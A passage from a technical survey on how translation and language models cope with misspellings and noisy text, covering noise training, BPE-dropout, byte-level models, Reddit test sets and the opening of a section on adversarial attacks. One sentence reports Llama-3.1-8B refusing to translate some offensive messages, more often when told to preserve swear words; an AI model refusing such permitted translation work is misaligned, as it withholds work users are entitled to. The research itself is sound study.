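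| French | 3.32% | 37.34 | 38.49 | +1.15 |
| French | 13.47% | 30.48 | 34.07 | +3.59 |
| French | 53.74% | 11.48 | 19.43 | +7.95 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 | −0.39 |
| Czech | 1.56% | 26.63 | 26.51 | −0.12 |
| Czech | 6.14% | 24.31 | 24.91 | +0.60 |
| Czech | 24.53% | 16.64 | 18.91 | +2.27 |

At the highest error rates, training with noise recovered 50% of the lost BLEU in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. It changed the scores on clean text by less than 1 BLEU in either direction, which Karpukhin and colleagues regard as fluctuation.

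The benefit is much smaller at the error rates of ordinary writing. In German, noise training lowered BLEU by 0.67 on clean text and raised it by 0.22 when 2.44% of the words were misspelled. If the difference changes steadily between these two points, noise training helps once more than about 1.8% of words are misspelled. The exam writers that Flor and colleagues studied misspelled 2.74%, so the gain would be slight for text like theirs, but noticeable for writers who misspell one word in ten.

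To find out which errors mattered, Karpukhin and colleagues trained some German models on a single type of noise (with 90% of the words clean) and others on the full mixture minus one type. They tested each model at the highest rate of natural errors, where the model trained on clean text scored 12.49 BLEU and the one trained on the full mixture scored 23.34.

| Type of noise | This type alone | All the other types |
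|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion was by far the most useful type of noise. It raised BLEU by 4.90 by itself, and leaving it out of the mixture lowered BLEU by 8.38. Leaving out swaps lowered it very little. Substitution was slightly harmful on its own, yet the mixture was 3.11 BLEU worse without it, so the value of one type of noise depends on what else is in the training text. The trend was the same for French and Czech.

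Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters, which forces the filters to recognize a word even when its parts have moved. A simpler explanation, which could also be true alongside theirs, is that people often leave out letters, as they did in about a third of the German errors that Belinkov and Bisk sorted by hand.

### Why the two studies disagree

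Belinkov and Bisk's noise programs could not delete or insert letters. When Karpukhin and colleagues removed deletions from their noise mixture, the gain over training on clean text fell from 10.85 BLEU to 2.47, close to the 1.57 gained by training on shuffles and typos in the earlier study. The type of noise therefore seems to explain most of the disagreement about natural errors.

The amount of noise differed too. Belinkov and Bisk damaged nearly every word, while Karpukhin and colleagues left more than half of them intact. This probably explains why training on synthetic noise lowered BLEU on clean German text by 2.76 points in the first study and only 0.67 in the second. The amount of noise may also have affected the scores on natural errors, but nobody tested the four-part mixture at several noise levels, so how much it contributed is unknown. The networks were also different, and only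 the second study drew new errors on every pass through the training data.

So the claim that synthetic noise doesn't prepare a model for natural errors holds for shuffles and keyboard typos, but not for synthetic noise in general. Even with the better mixture, the German model scored almost 11 BLEU lower than on clean text. The model trained on natural errors lost almost nothing, but it benefited from the shared look-up table.

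Karpukhin and colleagues give practical reasons for avoiding natural errors in training. Collecting them takes a lot of work in each language, and spelling mistakes vary between groups of people and over time. Neither study trained on the misspellings of one group of writers and tested on those of another, so we don't know how much of the advantage of natural errors would remain when the writers are different.

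### Noise that imitates social media

Both studies tested on fluent TED transcripts with misspellings inserted. Karpukhin and colleagues also tried their noise-trained models on real Reddit posts and found no clear gain. The BLEU score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 in the other direction. They point out that misspellings aren't especially common in these posts, which differ from edited prose more in their slang, new names, borrowed words, grammar and emoticons. Many of the unusual spellings, such as "catho" for "catholique", are also too far from the standard form for one-letter noise to help.

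Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate more of what makes such posts difficult. Their starting model, a small French–English one trained on European Parliament speeches, scored 14.42 BLEU on Reddit posts. They then continued training it on 100,000 of the same sentence pairs with noise added, and compared several ways of making the noise.

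In the simplest version, a program went through the text word by word, adding or dropping a letter with a probability of 4% and inserting swear words, stray function words and emoticons at lower rates. The score on Reddit posts fell to 13.53. The spelling errors were of the two types that had helped most with inserted misspellings, so this result fits the view that spelling isn't the main problem in such posts. When Vaibhav and colleagues tested the method on clean text, the swear words did the most harm, perhaps because the program put them in random places where people wouldn't use them.

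The other method, back-translation, uses one model to translate a French sentence into English and a second to translate it back into French. Vaibhav and colleagues trained both models on TED talks and Reddit posts, then paired the resulting paraphrases, which were slightly garbled, with the original English. Training on these pairs raised the score to 18.71. In a further version, they tagged every sentence in the two models' training text with its origin. Putting the Reddit tag at the start of a parliamentary sentence then made the output more informal, which brought the score to 20.49.

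Vaibhav and colleagues credit the gain to the quality of the noise and stress that they didn't train the translation model on Reddit text at this stage. But the two models that made the paraphrases had been trained on Reddit text, so the translation model learned about Reddit language indirectly.

Training directly on about 20,000 real Reddit pairs raised the original model's score to 23.74 BLEU. Models first trained on simple noise or tagged paraphrases reached 25.05 and 25.75. A control model first trained on clean TED talks reached 24.10, so some of the benefit comes from extra training on other text. Real examples from the target source helped more than any of the imitations, though the imitations still added 1 or 2 BLEU on top of them.

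### Varying how the model cuts up words

BPE always splits a word the same way, so the model gets little training on the pieces that a common word breaks into after a typo. Two methods train the model on such pieces without adding misspellings to the training text.

The first, subword regularization, comes from Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*. A vocabulary that includes single letters allows many ways to cut up the same text. "Hello", for instance, can become "Hell" and "o", or "H" and "ello". Kudo gives every piece a probability based on how often it occurs, and the probability of a segmentation *s* is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Each time a sentence comes up in training, the program takes the *l* most probable segmentations and draws one of them with probability

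$$\frac{P(s)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{l}P(s_j)^{\alpha}}$$

The constant α controls how varied the segmentations are. A high value makes the program choose the most probable one almost every time, and zero makes all of them equally likely. With α = 0.1, one of the settings in the experiments, a segmentation a hundred times as probable as another is chosen only about 1.6 times as often. At translation time, the program normally uses only the most probable segmentation.

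Kudo reports gains of 1 to 2 BLEU for most language pairs on ordinary test sets, and larger gains on unfamiliar kinds of text. From German to English, the score rose from 22.74 to 32.66 on patents and from 26.24 to 30.90 on search queries. The experiments didn't isolate misspellings, which are common in queries, so these gains may come mainly from rare words. The method needs its own segmentation model in place of BPE. An optional step translates up to 64 segmentations of each sentence and keeps the best result, which adds a lot of computing.

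*BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) gets the same variety more simply. It keeps the ordinary BPE merges, but at each step of splitting a training word, it ignores each possible merge with a probability of 10%. With the toy merges from the first section, "lower" usually becomes "low" and "er", but sometimes "lo", "w" and "er". At translation time, it applies all the merges.

Provilkov and colleagues then tested their models on text in which a program had removed, inserted or substituted a letter in about one word in ten. The German–English score on this misspelled text was 29.71 BLEU with ordinary BPE and 32.03 with BPE-dropout. Most of this 2.32-point gain isn't specific to misspellings, because BPE-dropout also raised the score on clean text, from 32.69 to 34.19. The misspellings lowered the ordinary model's score by 2.98 BLEU and the BPE-dropout model's by 2.16. Across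 the four models in the test, BPE-dropout reduced this loss by 28% to 44%, which is a good result given that the models had not been trained on misspelled text.

The vectors the models learned suggest why BPE-dropout works. Provilkov and colleagues listed the ten nearest neighbors of each piece. After ordinary training, the neighbors of rare pieces were often unrelated. For example, the closest neighbors of "comptroll" included "yugosl" and "sophistic". After training with BPE-dropout, they included "comptroller", "controll" and "controlled". When pieces with similar spellings have similar vectors, a typo that replaces one piece with another does less harm.

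Sentences cut up this way are about 25% longer, and training takes more steps. The German–English model needed 525,000 batches of text instead of 447,000, and one English–French model needed 600,000 instead of 100,000. Translation was at most 3% slower. With 16 million training pairs, Provilkov and colleagues found that the method helped only when they applied it to the source language alone. Applying it to both languages lowered the score on clean text by 0.7 BLEU.

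### Translating from a picture of the text

Because people read shapes on a page, *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (Salesky, Etter and Post, 2021) gives a translation model pictures of its input instead of token numbers. A program draws the sentence as a grayscale image and cuts it into overlapping vertical slices. A small network turns each slice into a vector, and an ordinary transformer takes these vectors in place of subword vectors. The output still uses subwords.

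Swapping two letters changes only the few slices that show them. In the most heavily scrambled German test, the visual model scored 25.9 BLEU and the subword model 1.9. When only 10% of the words had scrambled letters, the two models scored about the same in most languages, because the subword model could still rely on the intact words.

The visual model had an even greater advantage when letters were replaced with lookalikes that have different codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of "a". It lost almost no quality when Salesky and colleagues replaced every Russian letter that had a Latin lookalike, while a character model scored 0.2 BLEU when they did this to half of the words. The visual model lost quality when digits replaced letters, as in "h4nche" for "hanche" ("hip"), because "4" doesn't look much like "a" in most fonts.

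These tests left out deletions and insertions, the errors that had mattered most in noise training. On text people had written themselves, the visual model's gains were small. It scored 20.4 BLEU on German Reddit posts against 18.2 for the subword model, but it was also 1.5 BLEU better on clean German. A character model scored 20.7 on the same posts. On French posts, the subword and visual models were nearly level, at 26.4 and 26.3.

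On clean TED talks, the visual model scored 0.4 to 1.3 BLEU lower than the subword model in six of seven languages. With larger training sets, it scored 1.0 BLEU lower in German and 1.1 higher in Chinese. Training took 1.2 to 3.9 times as long as with subwords, depending on how closely the slices were spaced. At the spacing that usually worked best, it took about twice as long.

### Reading single characters or bytes

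The most direct way to stop a tokenizer from breaking up misspelled words is to do without one, as character-level models do. However, translation developers mostly ignored the early character-level models. *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?* (Libovický, Schmid and Fraser, 2021) reviewed 145 papers describing entries to an annual translation competition between 2018 and 2020 and found that only two used character-level input or output.

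Their own experiments suggest why. On small training sets, subwords gave better translations in every direction except into Arabic. From German to English, for example, the score was 31.6 BLEU with subwords and 29.4 with single characters. Character models were more robust to noise in the source text. But a sentence contains several times as many characters as subwords, and Libovický and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made training 5.6 times slower and translation 4.7 times slower. Most competition entries also relied on machine translations of large amounts of extra text for training, and a fivefold slowdown would make this take far longer.

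ByT5, a general language model from Google, goes further and reads bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, and other characters take two or more. Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) built ByT5 as a counterpart to mT5, a multilingual subword model with the same number of parameters. In the large version of mT5, 42% of the parameters belong to the vocabulary. A byte model needs vectors for only 256 byte values and a few special symbols, so Xue and colleagues could put the rest into the main network. They also made the encoder three times as deep as the decoder, possibly because it has to make up for the lack of a subword vocabulary.

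They tested both models in fifteen languages on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On clean text, mT5 got 81.1% right and ByT5 79.7%. The table shows how many percentage points each lost under noise, first when the noise was new to the model and then when the researchers had also added it to the task's training examples.

| Noise | mT5, new noise | ByT5, new noise | mT5, noise in training | ByT5, noise in training |
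|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters deleted | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Spaced capitals ("A N O W L") | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |
| Random capitals ("rANdOm") | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

ByT5 lost less in every case. Its lead was widest on capitals, which change a word's tokens completely but aren't misspellings. Deletion is the closest of the four to an ordinary typo, and noise training helped the subword model more there than switching to bytes did. After training on deletions, mT5 got 70.9% right on text with missing letters, compared with 68.3% for a ByT5 that hadn't trained on them. With noise training for both, the difference was less than 1 point. Bytes therefore help with this kind of error mainly when the model hasn't been trained on it.

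ByT5 took about 33% longer to train than mT5 on the same hardware, and was trained on only a quarter as much text. It was also 6.4 to 9.5 times slower to use on the sentence task and 3.7 to 6.4 times slower on summarizing documents. On standard English classification tests, ByT5 was better than mT5 at small sizes and slightly worse at large ones. On one common benchmark, the largest ByT5 model scored 90.1 and the largest mT5 model scored 90.7.

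### Grouping bytes to save time

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, set out to remove the speed penalty. Their model reads bytes but does most of its work on groups of bytes called patches. A small language model first estimates how hard each next byte is to predict. It measures this by entropy, where *p*(*v*) is the probability it gives to byte value *v*:

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)$$

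In the basic version, a new patch begins wherever *H* rises above a set threshold. The first letter of a name is hard to guess, so it starts a patch, and the predictable letters that follow form a longer one. A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into a vector, the large main network processes the vectors, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. Unlike a token, a patch doesn't come from a fixed list, and the model still has access to its spelling. A typo makes the next letters harder to predict, so a misspelled word should tend to get more patches and therefore more computation.

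Pagnoni and colleagues trained a version with 8 billion parameters and compared it with two subword models from Meta's Llama family. One was trained on the same data and the other, Llama 3.1, on 16 times as much. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a short text.

| Text | Llama 3, same data | Llama 3.1, 16 times the data | Byte Latent Transformer |
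|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| 10% of characters deleted | 53.8 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| Characters repeated | 57.0 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| Spaced capitals | 45.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Average of five kinds of noise | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |

Averaged over all the noise, the byte model was 7.4 points better than the subword model trained on the same data. On deletions it was 4.4 points better, but it already led by 1.5 points on clean text. Llama 3.1 matched the byte model's average without any change of units, so training on much more text can also make a model robust. But Llama 3.1 still handled spelling poorly, scoring 20.0 against the byte model's 54.1 on a test that includes swapping, inserting and deleting letters and words.

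The byte model did no worse on clean text, averaging 61.1 over seven standard tests, compared with 60.0 for the Llama model trained on the same data with the same amount of computing. Longer patches can cut the computing needed to run the model by up to half, but they lower scores slightly. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, though, and Pagnoni and colleagues warn that their model may still run more slowly in practice because existing software suits subword models better.

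### Bytes and subwords in 2025 and 2026

The newer comparisons confirm that the tokenizer matters for misspellings, but they disagree on how much a developer gains by removing it. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how fast different models get worse as noise increases. Very different models declined along nearly the same curve when the noise removed whole words, but along separate curves when it changed characters. They attribute this to the tokenizer, because one changed letter disturbs the sequence of tokens far more than a missing word does. They also found that training on noise can make a model robust to the scale of noise a developer chooses.

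Reading text in smaller units generally makes models less vulnerable to typos, but the smallest units aren't always best. In the fourteen-tokenizer comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, tokenizers that keep words whole tended to be more vulnerable to typos than those that use smaller pieces, but the byte-level model did slightly worse than average on English typos. *KOMBO* (2026) raised the typo rate in Korean text in steps from 0% to 40%. Subword models were highly vulnerable, while the performance of models that read whole Korean characters, or the letters within them, declined gradually.

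Breaking a word into more pieces may also matter less than how the model represents those pieces. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps an ordinary BPE tokenizer but builds each token's vector from its bytes, so tokens with similar spellings start with similar vectors. Typos added as many tokens as in a standard model, about 8% on average, but changed the model's predictions less. This is weak evidence because the test had only 110 pairs of prompts and one training run, though it agrees with what BPE-dropout does to the vectors of similar pieces.

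*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that byte models consistently struggle to match subword models in training efficiency and in performance on later tasks. One way around this is to convert a trained subword model into a byte model. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) does this with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, then trains both the original and the byte versions on noisy HellaSwag questions.

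After this noise training, the best byte version averaged 58.97 on noisy questions, and the original subword model averaged 57.23. The gap was much wider on text with spaces between all the letters, where the subword model stayed at 46.59 after ten passes through the noisy training set, while a byte model rose from 48.78 to 56.07. As with ByT5, the choice of units mattered most for unusual formatting, and noise training narrowed the gap between the two kinds of model on other noise.

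## Translating text that people really wrote

Most of the tests so far add misspellings to clean text. Researchers have also collected messages as people wrote them and had professionals translate them. Misspellings are a fairly small part of the difficulty of translating these messages, and that part is hard to measure because few collections include corrected versions of the sentences.

### Reddit comments in MTNT

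The best-known collection comes from Michel and Neubig's *MTNT* (2018), short for "machine translation of noisy text". Karpukhin and colleagues' noise training brought no clear gain on the Reddit posts from this collection.

Michel and Neubig gathered comments in English, French and Japanese to find ones unlike the clean text that translation systems usually train on. They first dropped comments with links, posts by bots and text in other languages. An English or French comment then had to contain at least one word that never occurred in a large body of clean text. A small language model trained on the clean text scored every line, and a comment qualified only if at least one of its lines scored lower than 99% of the clean sentences. Michel and Neubig then removed the extremes, such as pictures made of characters and nearly ordinary prose, and randomly picked 15,000 comments per language.

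Professionals translated the English comments into French and Japanese, and the French and Japanese comments into English. The quality varied, so Michel and Neubig checked the test sets by hand and kept about 1,000 sentence pairs for each direction. The training sets, which they checked less closely, range from 5,775 pairs (English to Japanese) to 36,058 pairs (English to French).

The comments contain misspellings ("accross") and grammar mistakes ("a tons of"). They also contain spoken forms ("wanna"), slang ("tbh" for "to be honest"), Reddit jargon ("upvote"), names without capitals, dialect, emojis, swear words and code-switching (mixing languages, as in "This is so kawaii").

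The commercial checker Grammarly found 2.18 spelling errors per 100 tokens in the English test text. That is ten times the rate in edited news, but a little lower than in the exam essays that Flor and colleagues studied. The rate isn't higher partly because text could pass the first filter with a single unknown word, which might be a new name or a slang term rather than a typo. The French rate was 4.60, but the French checker tended to count names as errors and found 2.78 per 100 tokens even in edited news.

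Michel and Neubig's English–French model scored 33.5 BLEU on news and 21.8 on MTNT. Misspellings probably account for only a small part of this gap of almost 12 points. Belinkov and Bisk's German system lost about 0.8 BLEU for each percentage point of misspelled words, and at that rate the misspellings in MTNT would lower the score by 1.7 BLEU. This estimate is rough, because the languages and models differ and BLEU scores on different test sets aren't strictly comparable.

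Style accounts for some of the rest. The French–English model overused "I do not" and "it is not" where the human translators preferred "I don't" and "it's", and BLEU counts each difference as a mismatch.

Further training on MTNT's own sentence pairs raised the scores by 3.2 to 8.0 BLEU, depending on the translation direction, but the French–English model still failed on very informal comments. Before this training, it had rendered "upvotes" as "Yupvoots". Afterward, it got that word right but still translated "truc" ("thing"), a common and correctly spelled word, as "nucleus". Michel and Neubig concluded that simple adaptation to Reddit text doesn't solve the problem.

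### The shared tasks of 2019 and 2020

The annual machine translation conference WMT then held two competitions on robustness. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) reports on the first, which drew 23 submissions from 11 teams. The organizers collected new Reddit test sets in the same way as MTNT, with 1,100 to 1,400 samples for each translation direction. Professional translators, who could see the source and the reference translation, rated the outputs from 1 to 100.

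Naver Labs Europe had the best BLEU score in all four directions and the best human rating in three. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux, 2019) breaks down the scores. Each row of the table adds to the system in the row above.

| System | French to English | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Michel and Neubig's baseline | 25.6 | 22.1 |
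| Large transformer with far more training data, filtered | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| Plus MTNT pairs, with tags for the origin of each sentence | 45.0 | 39.0 |
| Plus back-translation and artificial errors | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Four such models combined | 47.9 | 41.4 |

The team gained 22.3 points from French to English, 15.3 of them before adding any Reddit text. The artificial errors included letter swaps, missing accents and common confusions such as "your" for "you're". They added at most part of the 2.0 points in the fourth row, because the team introduced back-translation in the same step, machine-translating ordinary English text into French to make extra training pairs. From English to Japanese, the artificial errors and back-translation together added only 0.2 points.

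Cleaning the training data had a larger effect. Without filtering, the French–English system left 126 of the roughly 1,000 sentences in the 2018 test set in French. It translated 46 others into unrelated English. For example, a sentence congratulating someone on finding a champion became "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!" Bad sentence pairs from the web, the kind of training noise that Khayrallah and Koehn studied, caused these errors. Removing pairs in the wrong language or with mismatched lengths raised the score from 34.4 to 39.6 BLEU.

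Li and colleagues concluded that, to improve further, the top systems needed methods aimed specifically at noise, while Bérard and colleagues found that their own special handling of capitals, emojis and misspellings had little or no effect on BLEU. Both may be right. Li and colleagues show that the Naver system was much better than its rivals at words written all in capitals, but Bérard and colleagues counted only 36 unusually capitalized words in a whole test set, too few to affect the score.

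Another team, from the Japanese company NTT, replaced emojis and emoticons with a placeholder and restored the originals after translation, which added 1.4 BLEU from Japanese to English and 0.7 in the other direction. This method doesn't address spelling, however. A team from Carnegie Mellon University came closest to testing spelling correction, with a model that rewrote the noisy sentence in clean French before translating it. The team attributed its improvement to the extra training data it had generated, not to the rewriting step.

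Trivial differences also had a large effect on BLEU. The French references used typographic quotation marks and apostrophes, unlike most of the training text. Replacing the marks in the output raised Naver Labs' English-to-French score by 5 BLEU, more than twice the gain from adding the MTNT pairs.

*Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a second competition, designed to limit how much teams could adapt their systems to the test text. In the main phase, teams had no information about the kinds of text in the test. It contained Wikipedia editors' comments, many of them abusive, along with Reddit comments and sentences from a speech collection. In a later phase, teams received some training pairs from one kind of text.

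Most teams entered systems they had built for translating news. Only Naver Labs and the French laboratory LIMSI specifically tried to make theirs robust. Both added artificial errors to the training text. Specia and colleagues report that this was not successful overall, although Naver Labs found that errors combined with BPE-dropout helped with noisy text. A system from the phone maker OPPO, with no special measures against noise, received the highest human ratings on Reddit text in the main phase. Only Naver Labs entered the later phase. The score of its English–Japanese system rose from 2.64 to 2.82 on a five-point scale after the team adapted it on MTNT pairs.

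So the gains in both competitions came mostly from larger models, better training data and adaptation to the type of text. Adaptation and noise handling overlap, though, because MTNT's training pairs contain real misspellings. A model that adapts to them may learn some common misspellings along with the slang.

In 2020, raters also flagged errors that critically changed the meaning, such as a reversed negation or a wrong name. They found such errors in 36% to 51% of the systems' Reddit translations and in 16% to 18% of the professional references. The rate for the references is high enough that the raters probably applied the label too freely, but the comparison still suggests that the systems made serious errors at least twice as often as the professionals.

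### Separating misspellings from everything else

These scores don't measure how much harm the misspellings did. That would require translating each comment twice, once as written and once with only the spelling corrected, and comparing both outputs with the same reference. MTNT has references but no corrected comments. Peters and Martins (2024) point out in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* that nobody has labeled the errors in this kind of social media text, so their effect is hard to isolate.

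Writing by language learners comes closer to providing this control, because researchers on grammar correction have already had people correct it. In *Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers*, Anastasopoulos, Lui and colleagues (2019) used about 1,500 English sentences from the JFLEG collection, which has four corrected versions of each. Two professionals each translated half of the uncorrected sentences into Spanish, with instructions to write fluently and not reproduce the errors.

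One model was trained on clean text. Another was trained on six versions of each sentence, the original and five copies that each contained a different artificial error. The five errors were a missing letter and mistakes in an article, a preposition, a noun's number and verb agreement. These are the two models' BLEU scores on the test half of the collection.

| English input | Clean training | Training with errors |
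|---|---|---|
| Corrected by people (average of four) | 28.6 | 27.8 |
| As written | 26.2 | 26.8 |
| Corrected by a program | 27.0 | 26.7 |

The learners' errors lowered the clean model's score by 2.4 BLEU, and an automatic corrector recovered a third of that. Training with errors raised the score by 0.6 on the sentences as written and lowered it by 0.8 on the corrected ones. On the other half of the collection, the clean model lost 1.3 BLEU, less than the 1.8 gap between the best and worst of the four human corrections. The correctors had improved the phrasing as well as the grammar, so part of the difference may come from their choice of words.

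These losses are much smaller than those in Belinkov and Bisk's main tests, mostly because the sentences contain far fewer errors. In the 2018 version of the paper, Anastasopoulos and colleagues put the share of wrong tokens in the JFLEG sentences at 3.5% to 5%.

Most of those errors are grammatical, and grammatical errors seem to do less harm than misspellings. When Anastasopoulos and colleagues put a single error into each sentence of a news test, deleting one letter lowered the clean model's score by 3.4 BLEU. A wrong article lowered it by 1.7, a wrong preposition by 1.0 and a verb agreement error by 0.9. Only changing a noun between singular and plural lowered it more, by 3.7, and that change often alters the meaning. The news sentences average 24 words, so one missing letter damages about 4% of the words. The loss is therefore roughly 0.8 BLEU per percentage point of damaged words, the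 same as in Belinkov and Bisk's test at low error rates.

Other learner collections have corrections but no translations. In *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT*, Anastasopoulos instead used the system's own translation of the corrected sentence as the reference. The system, which had won a WMT 2018 competition in English–German translation, translated the original and the correction identically for 17.6% of 218,500 sentences. On one learning platform, the share of identical translations rose from 18% for beginners to 29% for advanced learners, who made about half as many errors.

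A different translation isn't necessarily a worse one, so Anastasopoulos also compared the size of the change in the output with the size of the change in the input. If *x* is the original sentence, *x̃* the corrected one, and *y* and *ỹ* their translations, the noise ratio is

$$\text{NR}=\frac{100-\text{BLEU}(y,\tilde{y})}{100-\text{BLEU}(x,\tilde{x})}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the translations differ more than the source sentences do. The average was about 2.5, so the system is unstable. Quality may drop less than this ratio suggests, because correcting one letter can lead the system to an equally good translation that shares few word sequences with the first.

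For social media, lexical normalization corpora fill part of the gap. In these, annotators have replaced nonstandard words with standard ones, such as "u" with "you". Peters and Martins appear to have been the first to use one of them, MultiLexNorm, for translation. It has no reference translations, so they had to score the output without any.

*RoCS-MT* (Bawden and Sagot, 2023) contains English Reddit comments selected for their nonstandard language, along with manually normalized versions and professional translations into French, German, Czech, Ukrainian and Russian. For example, it pairs the comment "Im lateraly cryign and shakigm rn" with "I'm literally crying and shaking right now" and gives one French reference for both, so a system's translations of the two versions can be compared against the same reference.

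Yandex Research's *Machine Translation*, which describes another competition, mentions a similar process for the 2019 Reddit comments. Annotators corrected spelling, grammar and punctuation before anyone wrote a Russian reference translation.

The control is still incomplete, because normalization removes slang, abbreviations and odd punctuation along with the typos. A system that does worse on the raw comment may have mistranslated the abbreviation "rn" rather than the typo "cryign". RoCS-MT labels the changed parts of each comment, so researchers could use the labels to put only the misspellings back into the normalized text.

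### What counts as a correct translation

Every BLEU score on such text depends on how the reference translators handled its nonstandard parts. Someone translating "OMG" into French can write it out in full, use a French equivalent or leave it unchanged. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared the translation instructions for four collections: RoCS-MT, FooTweets (English tweets about the 2014 football World Cup), and two French collections, MMTC and PFSMB. Where the instructions didn't cover something, they inferred the practice from the translations. In the table, "transfer" means using an equivalent nonstandard form in the target language, such as French "MDR" for "LOL".

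| In the source text | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Stretched words ("niceeee") | Correct | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Unusual capitals ("NOPE") | Correct | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Abbreviations ("gonna", "u") | Correct | Correct | Correct | Transfer |
| Acronyms ("TBH") | Expand if natural | Expand if natural | Transfer | Transfer |

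All four collections treat misspellings alike, and so did the translators of the learner sentences. The dispute is about style, but it's often hard to tell a misspelling from a deliberate choice. PFSMB contains the French message "Thomas stoplé qitte nabila je te rendrez heureus", which asks Thomas to please leave Nabila. "Stoplé" is a phonetic spelling of "s'il te plaît" ("please"), and the reference translation has "plizz" and "u" for "please" and "you". A system that understood every word and wrote correct English would lose points for not matching those spellings.

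Nishimwe and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving three language models each collection's rules in turn. The model that followed them best, Google's Gemma-2-9B, generally scored higher on COMET when the rules in its prompt were close to those the reference translations followed. Its score on MMTC rose by up to 9 points, mostly because the rules required it to keep the lists of usernames at the start of tweets, which it had been leaving out. On RoCS-MT, the matching rules added only 0.2 points because the model already tended to write standard language, and the rules from the other three collections lowered its score.

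The results from the other two models were less informative. Tower-7B, a model built for translation, largely did not follow the rules. Llama-3.1-8B refused to translate some offensive messages, and refused more often, up to 8% of the time, when the rules required it to preserve swear words.

The rules changed the style of Gemma's translations more than its handling of misspellings. They did help it include the misspelled "lateraly", which it had previously left out of the comment about crying and shaking. But it translated "stoplé" as "stopped" with or without the rules.

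Style probably also affected the earlier results. In 2019, raters gave NTT's English–Japanese system 66.5 points and Naver Labs' 63.9, although NTT's BLEU score was almost 1 point lower. Li and colleagues found NTT's output more colloquial. In 2020, a translation could earn the top rating only if it reflected the style of the source. Nishimwe and colleagues left MTNT out of their comparison because nothing is known about the instructions its translators received. They also describe a version of MTNT in which other researchers used GPT-4 to clean up the reference translations. That version is suitable for testing whether a system turns noisy text into standard prose, but it would penalize a system for keeping the writer's tone.

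For evaluations where style doesn't matter, Nishimwe and colleagues recommend using several references at different levels of formality or a score that needs no reference. The reference-free version of COMET gave nearly the same scores to Gemma's outputs under the different rules, though it tended to score the least standard ones lower. Where style does matter, they recommend giving the same written rules to the system and the judge. Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025*, have since corrected some of their normalized comments and translations and added alternative reference translations.

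## Searching for the most damaging edits in translation

On October 15, 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself next to a bulldozer, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. A police spokeswoman confirmed that police had arrested him by mistake and released him (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*). A Facebook engineering manager apologized for the translation in a statement to Gizmodo (*Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*).

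Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, give this case as a reason to study the worst failures of translation systems. They write that the system mistook the word for another that differs by one letter, which is plausible but unproven. Readers discussing the post under Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) identified the word as a correctly spelled colloquial greeting. Replacing one letter gives "slaughter them" and dropping one gives a form of "hurt", but one reader found a rare dictionary sense of the original verb, "to attack by morning". Whatever the cause, the worker hadn't made a typing error and nobody had planned an attack.

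The case does show that some wrong translations are far more harmful than others. BLEU gives no credit for either "attack them" or "fish bicycle" as a translation of "good morning", but Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that "attack them" is much worse.

### What counts as success

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. A translation is a whole sentence, though, and small changes in the source often change a word or two of it harmlessly. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) did not test attacks that aim only for a different output, because their method could achieve that every time.

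At the other extreme, the goal is to force a model to produce one particular sentence. This is harder than making a two-label classifier give its only wrong answer, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows more than 10<sup>89</sup> sequences of twenty words, and a given model may be unable to produce some of them from any input. Researchers have therefore chosen goals in between, such as lowering the BLEU score, removing a chosen word from the translation or inserting one.

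The source sentence causes a further problem. An edit can change what it means, and then a good translator should produce something different.

### Estimating the effect of a letter change

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a charCNN translation model trained on TED talks, similar to the one Belinkov and Bisk had tested with random errors. Their white-box attack used the model's gradients to predict which edits would do the most damage.

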